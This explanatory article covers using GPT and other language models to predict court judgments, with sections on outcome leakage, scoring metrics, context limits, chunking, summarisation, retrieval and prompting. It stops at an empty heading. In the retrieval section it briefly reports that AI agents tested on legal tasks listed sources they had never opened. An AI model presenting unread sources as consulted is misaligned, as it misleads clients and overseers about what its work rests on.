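# GPT models for predicting court judgments from long case documents: how they work, how they are tested, and the risks of using them in law

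## What it means to predict a court's judgment

Legal judgment prediction means inferring from the documents of a case how a court will decide it, including who wins, which charge applies, and what sentence or award follows. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to the 1950s, when researchers described "right to counsel" cases at the US Supreme Court by 26 factual elements, fitted a statistical model to 14 cases and tested it on another 14. Later researchers gave the text of cases to machine-learning programs. Recent ones include large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, which produce text in reply to a written request.

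*Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviews 171 papers from 2014 to 2023 and cites several with accuracies above 90%, including 99% for French courts and 98% for the European Court of Human Rights. Few of the 171 experiments involved predicting rulings that had not yet been made. How much a score means depends on which document the program read and when in the case it was written.

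### The documents of one case

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. One such complaint, Arki against Hungary (application no. 10755/14), is about cramped prison conditions. Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues (2021) use this case in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* to illustrate the path from application to judgment.

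An applicant starts by posting an application to the Court. Anyone predicting the outcome at this point has the applicant's account of events and perhaps the national courts' rulings, normally in the country's language. Most applications go no further. A single judge usually rejects those that fail the formal criteria, for instance because the applicant missed the deadline. In 2020 the Court dismissed 37,289 applications as inadmissible.

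In roughly 15 to 20% of applications, the Court "communicates" the case to the government. It publishes a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them, together with questions for the state. In the Arki summary, published on 6 June 2014, the Court asked whether the cramped conditions amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment, in breach of Article 3 of the Convention. The summary therefore already shows how the Court classifies the complaint in law. Years often pass between the summary and the judgment.

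By the time judges weigh the merits, on paper or at a hearing, the government has added its answer to the file and each side has revised its account in response to the other's. Medvedeva and McBride point out that witnesses at a hearing may also depart from their earlier statements. Researchers seldom see any of this because few courts publish the parties' submissions. The US Supreme Court is an exception.

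A court writes its judgment at the end of a case. A judgment of the European Court of Human Rights has sections on procedure, facts, domestic law, the Court's legal reasoning and the outcome, followed by any dissenting opinions. The facts section covers both the applicant's side and the state's, and courts include only the facts that bear on the legal rules they consider relevant. A lawyer advising the Arki applicants in 2014 could not have used that section because the Court had not yet written it.

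### Three tasks under one name

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) separates three kinds of work that researchers had all called prediction.

In outcome identification, a program reads the full judgment and finds the verdict stated there. A keyword search is often enough. The task is useful for collecting data. In *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts*, Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues tried to automate a search for eviction rulings that researchers had previously done by hand.

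Outcome classification uses the same judgment with the verdict, and often the court's reasoning, removed. The program must pick the outcome that fits the remaining text. Lawyers can learn from this which facts tend to accompany which result. However, the judges wrote that text knowing how the case ended, so their wording can reveal the outcome.

Forecasting uses only material that existed before the court decided. In the Arki case, that means the application or, from June 2014, the communicated summary. A litigant deciding whether to settle needs a forecast, because the other two tasks require a judgment that the litigant does not yet have.

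Medvedeva and colleagues ran classification and forecasting on the same Strasbourg cases to measure how much the choice of task matters. They trained three programs on cases judged up to a given year and tested them on cases judged the year after. One was a support vector machine, which weighs short sequences of words, and the other two built on BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Each program used the facts section of the judgment for classification and the communicated summary for forecasting. On cases judged in 2019, the macro-F1 (a score from 0 to 1, defined below) ranged from 0.79 to 0.92 for classification and from 0.60 to 0.65 for forecasting. Tests on 2016, 2017 and 2018 gave the same pattern. In 2020, classification fell to between 0.56 and 0.62, about level with forecasting. The researchers checked case length, vocabulary and the mix of states but found no explanation.

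Leaked wording may not explain the whole gap. A communicated summary gives one party's story, so a program that reads it also has less information. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) note in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* that scores on pre-decision documents in the experiment may drop both because the leakage is gone and because legally relevant information is missing.

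Forecasting is nonetheless the rarest of the three. Medvedeva and McBride found that only 12 of the 171 papers, about 7%, had data suitable for it, and only 7 of those used text. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) attributes the shortage to the use of facts that a judge has already settled as the usual input. Litigants have such facts only late in a case, if at all.

### What a GPT model does with a case

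A GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) model continues a text. The user writes a prompt, such as the communicated summary followed by an instruction to answer "violation" or "no violation". Software splits the prompt into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The model scores every token that could come next, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete.

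The prompt and answer together must fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. The facts section of a Strasbourg judgment averages about 2,000 words, or about 2,700 tokens. The BERT programs in the 2021 experiment could process only 512 and 1,024 tokens, so their input left out the end of a typical case. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, has a window of 128,000 tokens.

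A setting called temperature governs how the software picks the next token. If token i has score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose the software can choose only "violation" or "no", with scores of 2 and 1. At T = 1 it picks "violation" 73% of the time, and at T = 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. At T = 0 it always picks the word with the higher score, so researchers who want repeatable answers choose that setting. The 73% is the chance that the software picks the word "violation", and researchers have to test whether it also matches the chance that the Court will find a violation.

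A model's training data ends at a date called the training cut-off, so it cannot include the outcome of a case decided later. It may well include the outcome of an older case, and a test on that case then measures memory as well as inference.

A conventional classifier learns from the texts of past cases labelled with their outcomes. It returns one of a fixed set of labels, and its training is limited to a particular court and question. A GPT model has general training on a vast body of text and can attempt a case without any labelled examples. Watson and colleagues compared the two approaches on claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, although their language model came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, not the GPT family. They trained their classifiers on 32,030 labelled claims. They gave DeepSeek's model either no solved examples (zero-shot prompting) or five (few-shot prompting), and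 told it to return exactly one of the words Win, Lose or Other.

In *Forecasting the European Courts of Human Rights' Decisions*, Fernandes (2025) fine-tuned three GPT models (trained them further on labelled examples) on Strasbourg cases that GPT-4o had shortened. The best, based on GPT-4o, predicted 73% of outcomes correctly and identified 81% of the violations. Fernandes describes the inputs as petitions available at filing, but takes them from the Court's collection of communicated cases. Applicants do not have those summaries when they file, so the result applies to cases that the Court has already examined and passed on to the government.

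### The main test collections

Most published scores come from a handful of public datasets. Cui and colleagues listed 31 such datasets in six languages and observed that researchers mostly use a few of them.

LexGLUE is a benchmark of seven English-language legal datasets. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives their total size as about 235,000 instances. Two of the tasks use cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Given the facts in the judgment, a program must name the Convention articles that the Court found violated in one task, and those that the applicant alleged were violated in the other. LexGLUE also contains US Supreme Court opinions, but there the program only has to name the area of law, such as criminal procedure or civil rights, so a good score on that part is not evidence that it can predict who will win.

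CAIL2018 holds more than two million Chinese criminal cases. Given a description of the facts, the program must supply the applicable law articles, the charge and the prison term. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, notes in *Chinese AI and Law dataset (CAIL2018)* that the descriptions come from the judgments themselves, so the collection cannot be used to test forecasting. The three outputs differ greatly in difficulty. In a comparison in *VERDICT* (2026), a BERT model finds the right charge in 75.85% of cases and the right prison term, sorted into ten brackets, in 29.80%.

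The Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC) contains cases from the Supreme Court of India. According to *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023), its creators, Malik and colleagues, require a program to predict the outcome of a case and also to identify the passages that best justify it.

### How to read a score

Accuracy is the share of cases a program gets right. It can make a poor program look good when one outcome is much more common than the other. If 77 of 100 cases end in a violation, a program that answers "violation" every time without reading anything is 77% accurate. A program that reads the cases, but sometimes predicts a violation where there was none and sometimes misses one, could have lower accuracy.

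| Program | Right on the 77 violations | Right on the 23 others | Accuracy | F1 for "violation" | F1 for "no violation" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "violation" | 77 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Reads the cases | 63 | 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The first row's accuracy, 0.77, is the majority baseline, the score from always predicting the most common outcome. The second program has the same accuracy but can tell the two kinds of case apart to some degree, and macro-F1 shows the difference.

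F1 combines two quantities for each outcome. Precision is the share of the program's "violation" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of actual violations that it finds. For the program that always answers "violation", precision is 77/100 and recall is 77/77, so

F1 = 2 × 0.77 × 1 / (0.77 + 1) = 0.87.

Suppose 77 of 100 cases are violations and a model predicts "violation" every time. Its F1 is 0.87 for "violation" and zero for "no violation", because it never finds a "no violation" case. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, (0.87 + 0) / 2, or about 0.44, so the 23 rarer cases count for as much as the 77 common ones.

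In the Strasbourg experiment, 342 of the 509 test cases from 2020 ended in a violation, so a program that always answered "violation" would have been right 67% of the time. The best of the three forecasting programs was right 65% of the time. The forecasting programs did better on macro-F1, scoring 0.57 to 0.61, while always answering "violation" would have scored about 0.40. In 2019, when violations made up 58% of the test cases, the best forecasting program also beat this baseline on accuracy, at 67%.

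A model can have a good average score and still do badly on one outcome, so careful studies report each outcome separately. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) reports that a BERT model scored an F1 of 75.06 out of 100 on claims that the Strasbourg court upheld and 10.09 on claims that it rejected. Which error is more serious also depends on the use. Fernandes gave priority to recall on violations, reasoning that overlooking a genuine victim is worse than flagging a weak complaint.

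None of these measures accounts for how confident the model was. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model attaches 90% confidence to 50 predictions and 35 of them are right, its success rate in that group is 70% and it is overconfident by 20 points. Researchers often group predictions by confidence and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group, to get the expected calibration error. A model that answered "violation" with 77% confidence in all 100 invented cases would be perfectly calibrated but would not help tell one case from another. Medvedeva and McBride observe that lawyers rarely give a client only a "win", a "lose" or a percentage. Lawyers also explain that the law may change or that the court may not believe the client's account, which a single number cannot convey.

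### What researchers have measured and neglected

Published tests trail the newest models by several months or more. Fernandes submitted the thesis on GPT-4o in September 2025, sixteen months after OpenAI released that model, and Watson and colleagues used a DeepSeek model that was almost a year old when their paper appeared in July 2026. A weak result for an older model is therefore poor evidence about a current one. However, a high score on text that leaks the outcome is not a forecast, even if a stronger model achieves it.

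The tests change more slowly than the models. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, a position paper for the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Feng, Li and Ng (2026) acknowledge a decade of significant progress but argue that most research aims at better results on standard datasets, with "limited emphasis on the long-term advancement of the field". *VERDICT*, from March 2026, is an example. It presents a new method, and its evaluation includes accuracy and macro-F1 on CAIL2018, a dataset that was then eight years old.

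In *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models*, judgment prediction makes up 17% of the legal uses that researchers had tested, and 95.8% of the judgment prediction studies involve classification, typically a choice between two verdicts. Few also test reasoning. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) shows that this scoring misses differences in reasoning. Two answers may both correctly predict that a court will dismiss an insurance claim, while only one examines whether the accident met the conditions of the policy. A lawyer would find that answer more useful, but existing benchmarks score both the same. According to the same paper, no dataset covers the full range of civil and administrative cases, which account for up to 84.1% of court cases in the United States and 69.4% in South Korea.

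## Fitting a long case file into the model

The documents of a single case can exceed a model's context window. Posner and Saran (2026) ran into this problem in *Judge AI* when they asked GPT-4o to decide an appeal in a war crimes case, repeating an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges. Each judge had received instructions, a statement of agreed facts, a brief from each side, the statute of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, an earlier appeal decision as precedent, and the trial court's judgment.

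The trial judgment was about 229,000 tokens (164,000 words) long, and the precedent was about 54,000 tokens. The judgment alone was too long for GPT-4o's 128,000-token window. Posner and Saran also could not feed in the documents one after another, because GPT-4o keeps no memory between requests made through OpenAI's programming interface.

GPT-4o therefore shortened the two long documents first. Half of the trial judgment takes up about 115,000 tokens, which leaves some 13,000 for the instructions and the answer. GPT-4o summarised the first half, then the second half with the summary of the first in front of it. The halves overlapped by 500 characters, about 80 words. Finally, GPT-4o received the summaries with the full text of the facts, the briefs and the statute, and had to answer "affirm" or "reverse" with a paragraph of reasons. Its answers followed the precedent, regardless of how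 sympathetic the defendant seemed.

### How much fits

Most earlier models could have processed only a small part of these documents. BERT can process at most 512 tokens, and Longformer, a later model designed for longer texts, is usually limited to 4,096. GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's main model before GPT-4, had a limit of 16,385 tokens.

Recent GPT models take far more, but documents cannot fill the whole advertised window. Blackbox AI's *GPT-5.2 context limits* lists a 400,000-token window for GPT-5.2, of which the input may fill only 272,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a 1,050,000-token window, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output.

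| Model | Limit in tokens | Share of the judgment and precedent (283,000 tokens) that fits |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 512 | 0.2% |
| Longformer | 4,096 | 1.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16,385 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 272,000 | 96% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 922,000 | 100% |

The token limits for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o cover the input and the answer together. Posner and Saran left GPT-5.2 out of their later tests because its limit would have forced them to summarise again. The two long documents alone exceed that limit by 11,000 tokens, without the facts, the briefs or the statute.

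Price is another limit. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens. Reading the judgment and precedent once therefore costs about $5.66. Posner and Saran ran their experiment 100 times, which would cost $566 at that rate, before any discount for text OpenAI has stored from an earlier request.

Some case files are too long even for GPT-6 Astra, so anyone who wants to predict the outcome has to leave out part of the file. In *GAVEL*, a study of US civil rights lawsuits, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) note that the documents of one case easily exceed 100,000 tokens and sometimes exceed a million.

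### Cutting the text short

The simplest method is truncation, which keeps as many tokens as fit and discards the rest, regardless of what the discarded text contains.

In *Lawformer*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2021) found that descriptions of the facts in their Chinese cases averaged 1,260 tokens, and 64% exceeded BERT's limit of 512. A BERT-type model compares every token with every other, so doubling the text quadruples the computation. Their model, built on Longformer, compares most tokens only with nearby ones and some at regular intervals further away. It compares a few selected tokens with the whole text. The computation therefore grows in proportion to the length, and the model can read up to 4,096 tokens.

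The long-document model read up to eight times as much text as a BERT-type model trained on the same legal documents, which read only the first 512 tokens. The longer reading raised macro-F1 from 70.8 to 72.1 out of 100 for the charge in criminal cases, and from 31.3 to 33.0 for the applicable law in civil cases. These gains are small, probably because the opening of a fact description held most of what either model could use. In a separate test of finding similar cases, where documents averaged 6,319 tokens, the gain over the best truncated model was 6.6 points.

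Truncation also requires choosing which part to keep. *Exploring Large Language Models and Hierarchical Frameworks* (Prasad, Boughanem and Dkaki, 2024) tested this choice by using GPT-J, an open model not made by OpenAI despite its name, to classify US Supreme Court opinions by area of law. GPT-J did worst when given only the first 2,048 tokens of an opinion and best when given the second or third stretch of that length. On the longest opinions, its score varied more from one stretch to the next, and nobody knows in advance which stretch of a new document will be the useful one.

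For the Indian Supreme Court cases in the ILDC collection, the same researchers kept the end of each document. This passage is closest to the removed verdict and most likely to hint at it, but a file from a pending case has no such passage.

The end of a document can also matter in a pending case. Dou and colleagues found that settlement terms usually appear near the end of the documents in a lawsuit. When a case was too long for a model, they shortened every document from the end, in proportion to its length, which removed the part where those terms were likely to be.

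### Splitting the file and combining the parts

A program can instead read the whole file in pieces. Researchers call the pieces chunks and usually let neighbouring chunks overlap, so that a sentence at the boundary appears whole in at least one of them. If a document has L tokens, each chunk has c tokens and neighbours share o tokens, the number of chunks is

N = L / (c − o), rounded up.

Prasad and colleagues split documents into chunks of 512 tokens with an overlap of 90, so each chunk after the first adds 422 new tokens. The average Strasbourg case in their training data has 2,011 tokens, which makes 5 chunks. The trial judgment in Posner and Saran's experiment would make 543 chunks.

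Their system, MESc, is a hierarchical model, meaning that it first processes each chunk and then processes the results together. It works in four stages:

1. The researchers fine-tune a language model on individual chunks. Each chunk carries the outcome of the whole case as its label, even if that chunk only lists the parties.
2. The model turns every chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its content. The researchers take these numbers from the model's last four layers.
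3. A clustering program groups similar chunks from different cases. The groups stand in for parts of a judgment, such as facts or arguments, which nobody has marked in the text. Meanwhile a small second network relates the embeddings of one case to each other.
4. A final layer combines the output of the second network with the group labels and returns the outcome.

On the Indian cases, a BERT-type model trained on Indian law was right 76.0% of the time using only the last 512 tokens. MESc, built on the same model, reached 84.2%. Grouping the chunks added less than one percentage point.

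A bigger window removed most of the hierarchical model's advantage. GPT-J, fine-tuned on 2,048 tokens at a time, scored 83.7% on the Indian cases using only the last chunk. Adding the MESc stages did not improve this score, because more than 90% of the documents fitted into very few chunks of that size and there was little to combine. MESc did better than GPT-J alone on US opinions that filled at least four such chunks. A hierarchical model is therefore most useful when a document is several times longer than the window. For GPT-6 Astra, that would mean several million tokens.

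Splitting a document can separate passages that depend on each other, and overlapping the chunks does not fix this. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025) points out that legal documents often refer from one section to another. A clause on page 3 may limit liability "subject to Schedule 4", which may be 200 pages later. A model that reads them in separate chunks never processes their full text together. MESc's second network relates the embeddings of the two chunks, but an embedding is a rough summary and may not retain the exact exception.

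If the model writes text, researchers can carry notes from chunk to chunk instead of embeddings. Dou and colleagues split lawsuits into chunks of 16,000 tokens and had a model read them in date order, filling in a list of 26 facts such as the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought. At each step the model received the next chunk and the list so far. Recall, the share of the required facts present, was 28 points higher on average than in summaries that the five best commercial models wrote in one go, and 37 points higher for settlements. This comparison somewhat favors the method, since a summary has to be readable and a list does not. Errors also accumulated, as a wrong value tended to stay in the list through all later chunks. The best chunk-by-chunk run had an F1 of 38.8 out of 100, compared with 46.9 for GPT-4.1 when it received the whole case at once.

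### Summarising before predicting

*Large Language Model Prompt Chaining for Long Legal Document Classification* (Trautmann, 2023) combines summaries with solved examples in a prompt chain, a series of requests in which each answer becomes part of the next request. The models available to Trautmann, a researcher at Thomson Reuters Labs, could process only 2,048 tokens.

The chain splits a case into chunks that fit the summarising model, summarises each one, and then summarises the summaries until at most 128 tokens remain. Trautmann initially tried general models, but their summaries were generic and often left out the central legal issue. A model that other researchers had trained to summarise legal documents kept most of that issue.

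Next, a search program compares the short summary with summaries of cases whose results are known and picks the eight most similar. The last request contains these eight summaries with their correct labels, the new summary and the list of permitted answers. For cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the Court found any violation. The model was GPT-NeoX, another open model not made by OpenAI. Its scores on the 1,000 test cases were as follows.

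| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 0.847 | 0.459 |
| GPT-NeoX, full text, no examples | 0.707 | 0.521 |
| GPT-NeoX, summaries, eight examples | 0.779 | 0.527 |

The chain raised accuracy by 7 points but left it below the majority baseline, and it barely changed macro-F1. Most of the gain came from the model answering "yes" more often. Trautmann also changed both the length of the text and the number of examples, so the table does not show whether the summaries helped or hurt.

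On US Supreme Court opinions, the chain had to pick one of 13 areas of law. Flan-UL2, an open model from Google, classified 48.4% of 1,000 opinions correctly through the chain, while ChatGPT, given the full opinions and no examples, classified 43.8% correctly. ChatGPT had the higher macro-F1, 0.420 against 0.371, because the chain did poorly on the rarer areas. One reason may be that the prompt offered only the areas that occurred among the eight examples, so the model could not answer correctly when the right area was missing. A conventional classifier trained on labelled opinions did better than both, with 78.2% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.695. All of these models are long out of date, but researchers still shorten cases before predicting, as Fernandes did.

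Summaries can also change a document's legal meaning. *LLMs for LLMs* warns that a legal text may be vague on purpose, and that a summary can narrow it to one reading. If a contract requires repairs "within a reasonable time" and the summary replaces this with "promptly", a model that is given only the summary may treat a three-week delay as a breach.

When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with newer models that could take the full documents, some of them responded to the defendant's character, unlike GPT-4o. The difference more likely comes from the models than from the summaries GPT-4o was given. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries had removed the subtle cues about the defendant. But by their own description, Spamann and Klöhn had put those cues only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received unabridged. Posner and Saran could have checked by giving GPT-4.1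 both versions, but they gave it only the full one, and none of the models in their comparison read both.

### Retrieving passages

Retrieval selects the parts of a long case file that are most relevant to a question. The software splits the file into chunks, computes an embedding for each chunk and for the question, and puts only the chunks with the closest embeddings into the prompt. *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (2025) uses this method to condense long Indian judgments. Google's Gemini Pro turns the retrieved chunks into a structured summary with fields for the facts, issues, reasoning, statutes, precedents and final judgment. These summaries are meant for searching past cases. Anyone who reused them to test predictions would have to delete the reasoning and the final judgment, which reveal the outcome.

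Newer systems let the model search the case file itself. Dou and colleagues built an agent, a program in which a model chooses which tool to use next. It can list the documents of a case, read up to 10,000 tokens at a time, search for words or patterns, and add to its list of facts. To save space, it keeps the full results of only its last five actions and a one-line note on up to 95 earlier ones. The best version ran a separate agent for each of the 26 facts, using an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It scored 43.5, compared with 46.9 for GPT-4.1 reading everything, and processed 36% fewer tokens. It was more precise than the methods that read every page, but it found fewer of the facts.

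Retrieval fails when the decisive passage does not resemble the question. A search for "notice of defects" may miss an email saying "take until the 17th to finish your tests", even though that email may extend the deadline. Agents can also stop looking too soon. In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) tested agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in 12,510 attempts at legal work, using a benchmark from the legal software company Harvey. Some of the documents produced listed sources that the agent had never opened.

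### Reading the whole file at once

A model with a large enough context window can take in a whole case file and in principle connect any two passages, but it may not do so reliably. In 2023 Liu and colleagues placed the same piece of information at different points in a long prompt. Models answered best when it was near the beginning or the end and much worse when it was in the middle, a pattern now known as "lost in the middle". Even models built for long inputs showed it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) applies the finding to people who represent themselves in court. They tend to tell their story in chronological order and so bury the important facts, a habit that chief judges in a US survey named as one of the most common faults in such filings.

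Early legal tests also found that a model could accept a long text but use it poorly. In *InternLM-Law*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked three questions about each of 20 Chinese judgments longer than 20,000 characters. The answers were stated in the text and required no reasoning across passages. DISC-Law, a Chinese legal model that could accept the full judgments, scored an F1 of 37 out of 100. Their own model, trained on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, scored 85.

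The most detailed legal measurements for recent GPT models come from Dou and colleagues. They sorted 100 civil rights cases, 83 of them filed in 2025, by length into five groups of 20, from about 32,000 to about 512,000 tokens. Twelve models summarized each case, using a prompt that told them which facts to include. The researchers then compared the 26 facts in each summary with those in a legal expert's summary, which took one to four hours.

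GPT-4.1, which has a window of a million tokens, had an F1 of 57.9 out of 100 on the shortest cases and 58.8 at 64,000 tokens. Its score fell to 49.7 at 256,000 tokens and 47.3 at 512,000. GPT-5 showed no such decline, scoring 52.6 on the shortest cases and 55.4 on the longest, even though the researchers had to trim the longest to fit its window of 400,000 tokens. One possible reason for the difference is that the other commercial models wrote only 500 to 800 words on the longest cases, while the experts wrote about 1,200. Each length group contained different cases, so some of the variation may come from the difficulty of the cases rather than their length.

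The models left facts out more often than they invented them. Ten of the twelve had a precision at least 10 points higher than their recall. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, 59.1, and almost always gave the right filing date. On the three facts about settlements, it scored 0.12, 0.11 and 0 out of 1. Only 8 of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so these three scores are based on few examples.

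GPT-4.1 scored 46.9 when it searched for each fact separately in the full documents. GPT-5 scored 72.2 when it searched for the same facts in the experts' summaries. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in finding and selecting facts in a long file, though the two scores come from different models. The reference list also came from the experts' summaries, so a correct detail that the expert had thought unimportant would lower the score for the full documents.

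Geng and Liu (June 2026) found similar results for newer models, including GPT-5.5. Missing facts and wrong numbers or dates were the most common errors and increased fastest as inputs grew longer. Giving the model a stored summary or just more reasoning did not help. The strongest agent without Geng and Liu's additions met every requirement on about one task in eight. Their tasks involved drafting legal documents, and Dou and colleagues' involved writing summaries. Neither team asked for a verdict, so a 10-point loss in their tests does not mean a 10-point loss in predicting judgments. The effect on a prediction depends on which fact is missing, since a model may not need the filing date but can pick the wrong winner because of one missing email.

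### Finding out whether a decisive fact has gone missing

In an invented case, a company buys a packing machine under a contract that requires written notice of defects within 30 days of delivery. The seller delivers on 3 March. The buyer complains in writing on 9 April, 37 days later, and sues. In an email of 28 March, deep in the correspondence, the seller gives the buyer until 17 April to finish testing and report any faults.

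A model condenses a case file as follows: "The contract required written notice of defects within 30 days. The seller delivered on 3 March. The buyer gave notice on 9 April." If the model is then given only this summary and asked who will win, the natural answer is the seller. But the summary omits an email that gives the buyer a strong argument that the seller had extended the deadline. Checking the summary for false statements would not reveal the omission, because every sentence in it is true.

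A paired test can reveal the loss. The tester prepares two copies of the file that differ only in the email and runs both through every step, from summary to prediction. Each copy needs many runs, because answers vary by chance. When Posner and Saran later repeated their 100 runs with identical settings, 24 gave a different decision. Suppose the model predicts a win for the buyer in 3 of 25 runs with the email and 2 of 25 without it, so the email has had practically no influence. The tester then adds one sentence about the email to the summary by hand. If the buyer now wins in 21 of 25 runs, the original summary had left out the fact. If the figure stays near 3, the model had the fact but the prediction step failed to use it.

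Paired tests work only for facts that someone already knows to be important, while a checklist can cover more. Before seeing any summary, a lawyer lists the facts that a decision would need, and a person or a model grader (a language model that scores another model's answers) marks which of them the summary contains. If it contains 11 of 12, recall is 92%, which looks good even when the missing fact is the seller's email. The lawyer should therefore mark the facts that could change the result and count those separately. A standard list will not be enough, since Dou and colleagues found that 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts that fit none of the study's 26 headings.

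Software can do part of the checking without a language model. Geng and Liu gave their agents tools that compare the dates and figures in a draft with those in the sources. In the packing machine case, such a tool would flag 28 March and 17 April as dates that appear in the file but not in the summary. A large file will produce hundreds of such dates, most of them trivial, and a person still has to review them.

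If the model reads the whole file, there is no summary to inspect. The tester can instead run the model with the email at the start, in the middle and at the end of the file, keeping everything else the same, to see whether its position affects the prediction. If the model finds for the buyer only when the email comes first, it is not using all of the file, even though the whole file fits.

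## How a prediction is obtained: prompts, similar cases and tools

Even when the facts of a case fit into the model, its answer depends on the prompt. *Legal Syllogism Prompting* (Jiang and Yang, 2023) compares three ways of prompting, illustrated with a short Chinese case. A and B quarrel, and A kicks B to the ground, then uses coercion to take B's phone, worth 840 yuan. Under Chinese law this is robbery, which carries three to ten years in prison.

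### Asking with the facts alone

In the simplest prompt, a zero-shot open question, the user gives the facts and asks for the charge. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, answered "theft and assault", treating the kick and the taking as separate crimes.

An open question also lets the model use any name for the charge. Jiang and Yang first ran this prompt on about 35,000 cases from CAIL2018, and only about 30% of the answers were right. Most of the errors were inaccurate charge names. For example, the model answered "drunk driving" where the Chinese offence is "dangerous driving", which also covers overloading a vehicle.

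They then kept only eight common charges, chosen partly because the plain prompt did well on them, with 100 cases of each. On these cases, the plain prompt was right 64.5% of the time. Adding "Let us think step by step", a phrase that helps models with many reasoning problems, lowered this to 58.8%. In the phone case, the model listed the kick and the taking as two steps and again predicted theft and assault. In a theft case, it listed the defendant's surrender to the police as a step and concluded that the crimes were "theft and surrender".

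The best of the three prompts used the legal syllogism, in which the rule is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise, and the judgment is the conclusion. The prompt explains this in one sentence and asks the model to reason that way. In the phone case, the model wrote out the rule on robbery, then the facts that matched it, and concluded "robbery". Accuracy rose to 68.5%, which is 32 more correct answers out of 800 than with the plain prompt. It rose from 61% to 75% on property damage cases and from 41% to 45% on robbery, but fell from 94% to 91% on intentional injury.

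The legal rule is the weak point because the model writes it from memory. In one case, the model wrote that negligently causing serious injury constitutes intentional injury, and so predicted the wrong charge. In a robbery case, it cited Article 266, which covers fraud, instead of Article 263.

These results come from CAIL2018 fact descriptions, which average a few hundred words, far less than a full case file. Nobody can repeat the experiment because OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024.

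### Adding a list of outcomes and similar cases

Shui, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested prompts that contain more than the facts. They gave 560 cases from CAIL2018, five for each of 112 charges, to the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A search program compared the words of each case with those of 1,120 decided cases and picked the most similar. The researchers used the charges in those cases as a list of options and the cases themselves as solved examples. For the phone case, the options might be robbery, theft and intentional injury. An example might describe someone who pushed a woman over and took her necklace, with the label "robbery".

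| What the prompt contained | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 46.6% | 55.2% |
| Facts and options | 61.6% | 63.9% |
| Facts and four similar cases | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| Facts, options and four similar cases | 67.1% | 74.5% |

Options alone raised GPT-3.5's score by 15 points and GPT-4's by 9. Similar cases helped both models more than options did. GPT-3.5 did best with options and three cases (70.4%), so adding more cases did not always help.

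Few-shot examples could help just by showing the model what kind of answer to give. To check this, Shui and colleagues replaced the similar cases with one or two fixed cases unrelated to the question. GPT-3.5 stayed at about 47% and GPT-4 scored about 50%, so the benefit came from the content of the similar cases. The researchers conclude that such cases help a model recall legal knowledge. Copying explains part of the gain, since the most similar past case had the correct charge in 48% of the test cases. But GPT-3.5 reached 60% with that one case in the prompt, so it did more than copy.

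The inputs were again short. Half of the test cases had fewer than 400 tokens, and the researchers cut test cases off at 1,000 tokens and examples at 500, so four examples added at most 2,000 tokens. Four past case files of 100,000 tokens each would add 400,000, so anyone who uses this method on long files has to shorten the examples as well.

### When search alone does better

The search program could also predict without a language model, by taking the most common charge among the 17 most similar past cases, and it was right 57.7% of the time. GPT-4 did worse than this when it was given only the facts, and three smaller open models did worse with every prompt, including those that contained the search results.

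GPT-3.5 was more accurate than search alone once it had one similar case. Shui and colleagues then simulated better search programs by controlling how often the top result had the correct charge. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose as the search improved, but more slowly than the accuracy of the search itself. Beyond a certain point, copying the top result's charge was more accurate than asking GPT-3.5. Even when every example had the correct charge, GPT-3.5 sometimes chose a different charge.

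Suppose the top search result gives the correct charge in 90 of 100 cases. If the GPT model rejects 12 of those correct charges and fixes 4 of the 10 wrong ones, 82 answers are correct, 8 fewer than with search alone. A developer who combines search with a GPT model should therefore also publish the score for search alone.

Shui and colleagues reported in 2023 that OpenAI had announced both GPT versions would become unavailable after 13 September that year.

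### Small models that make the shortlist

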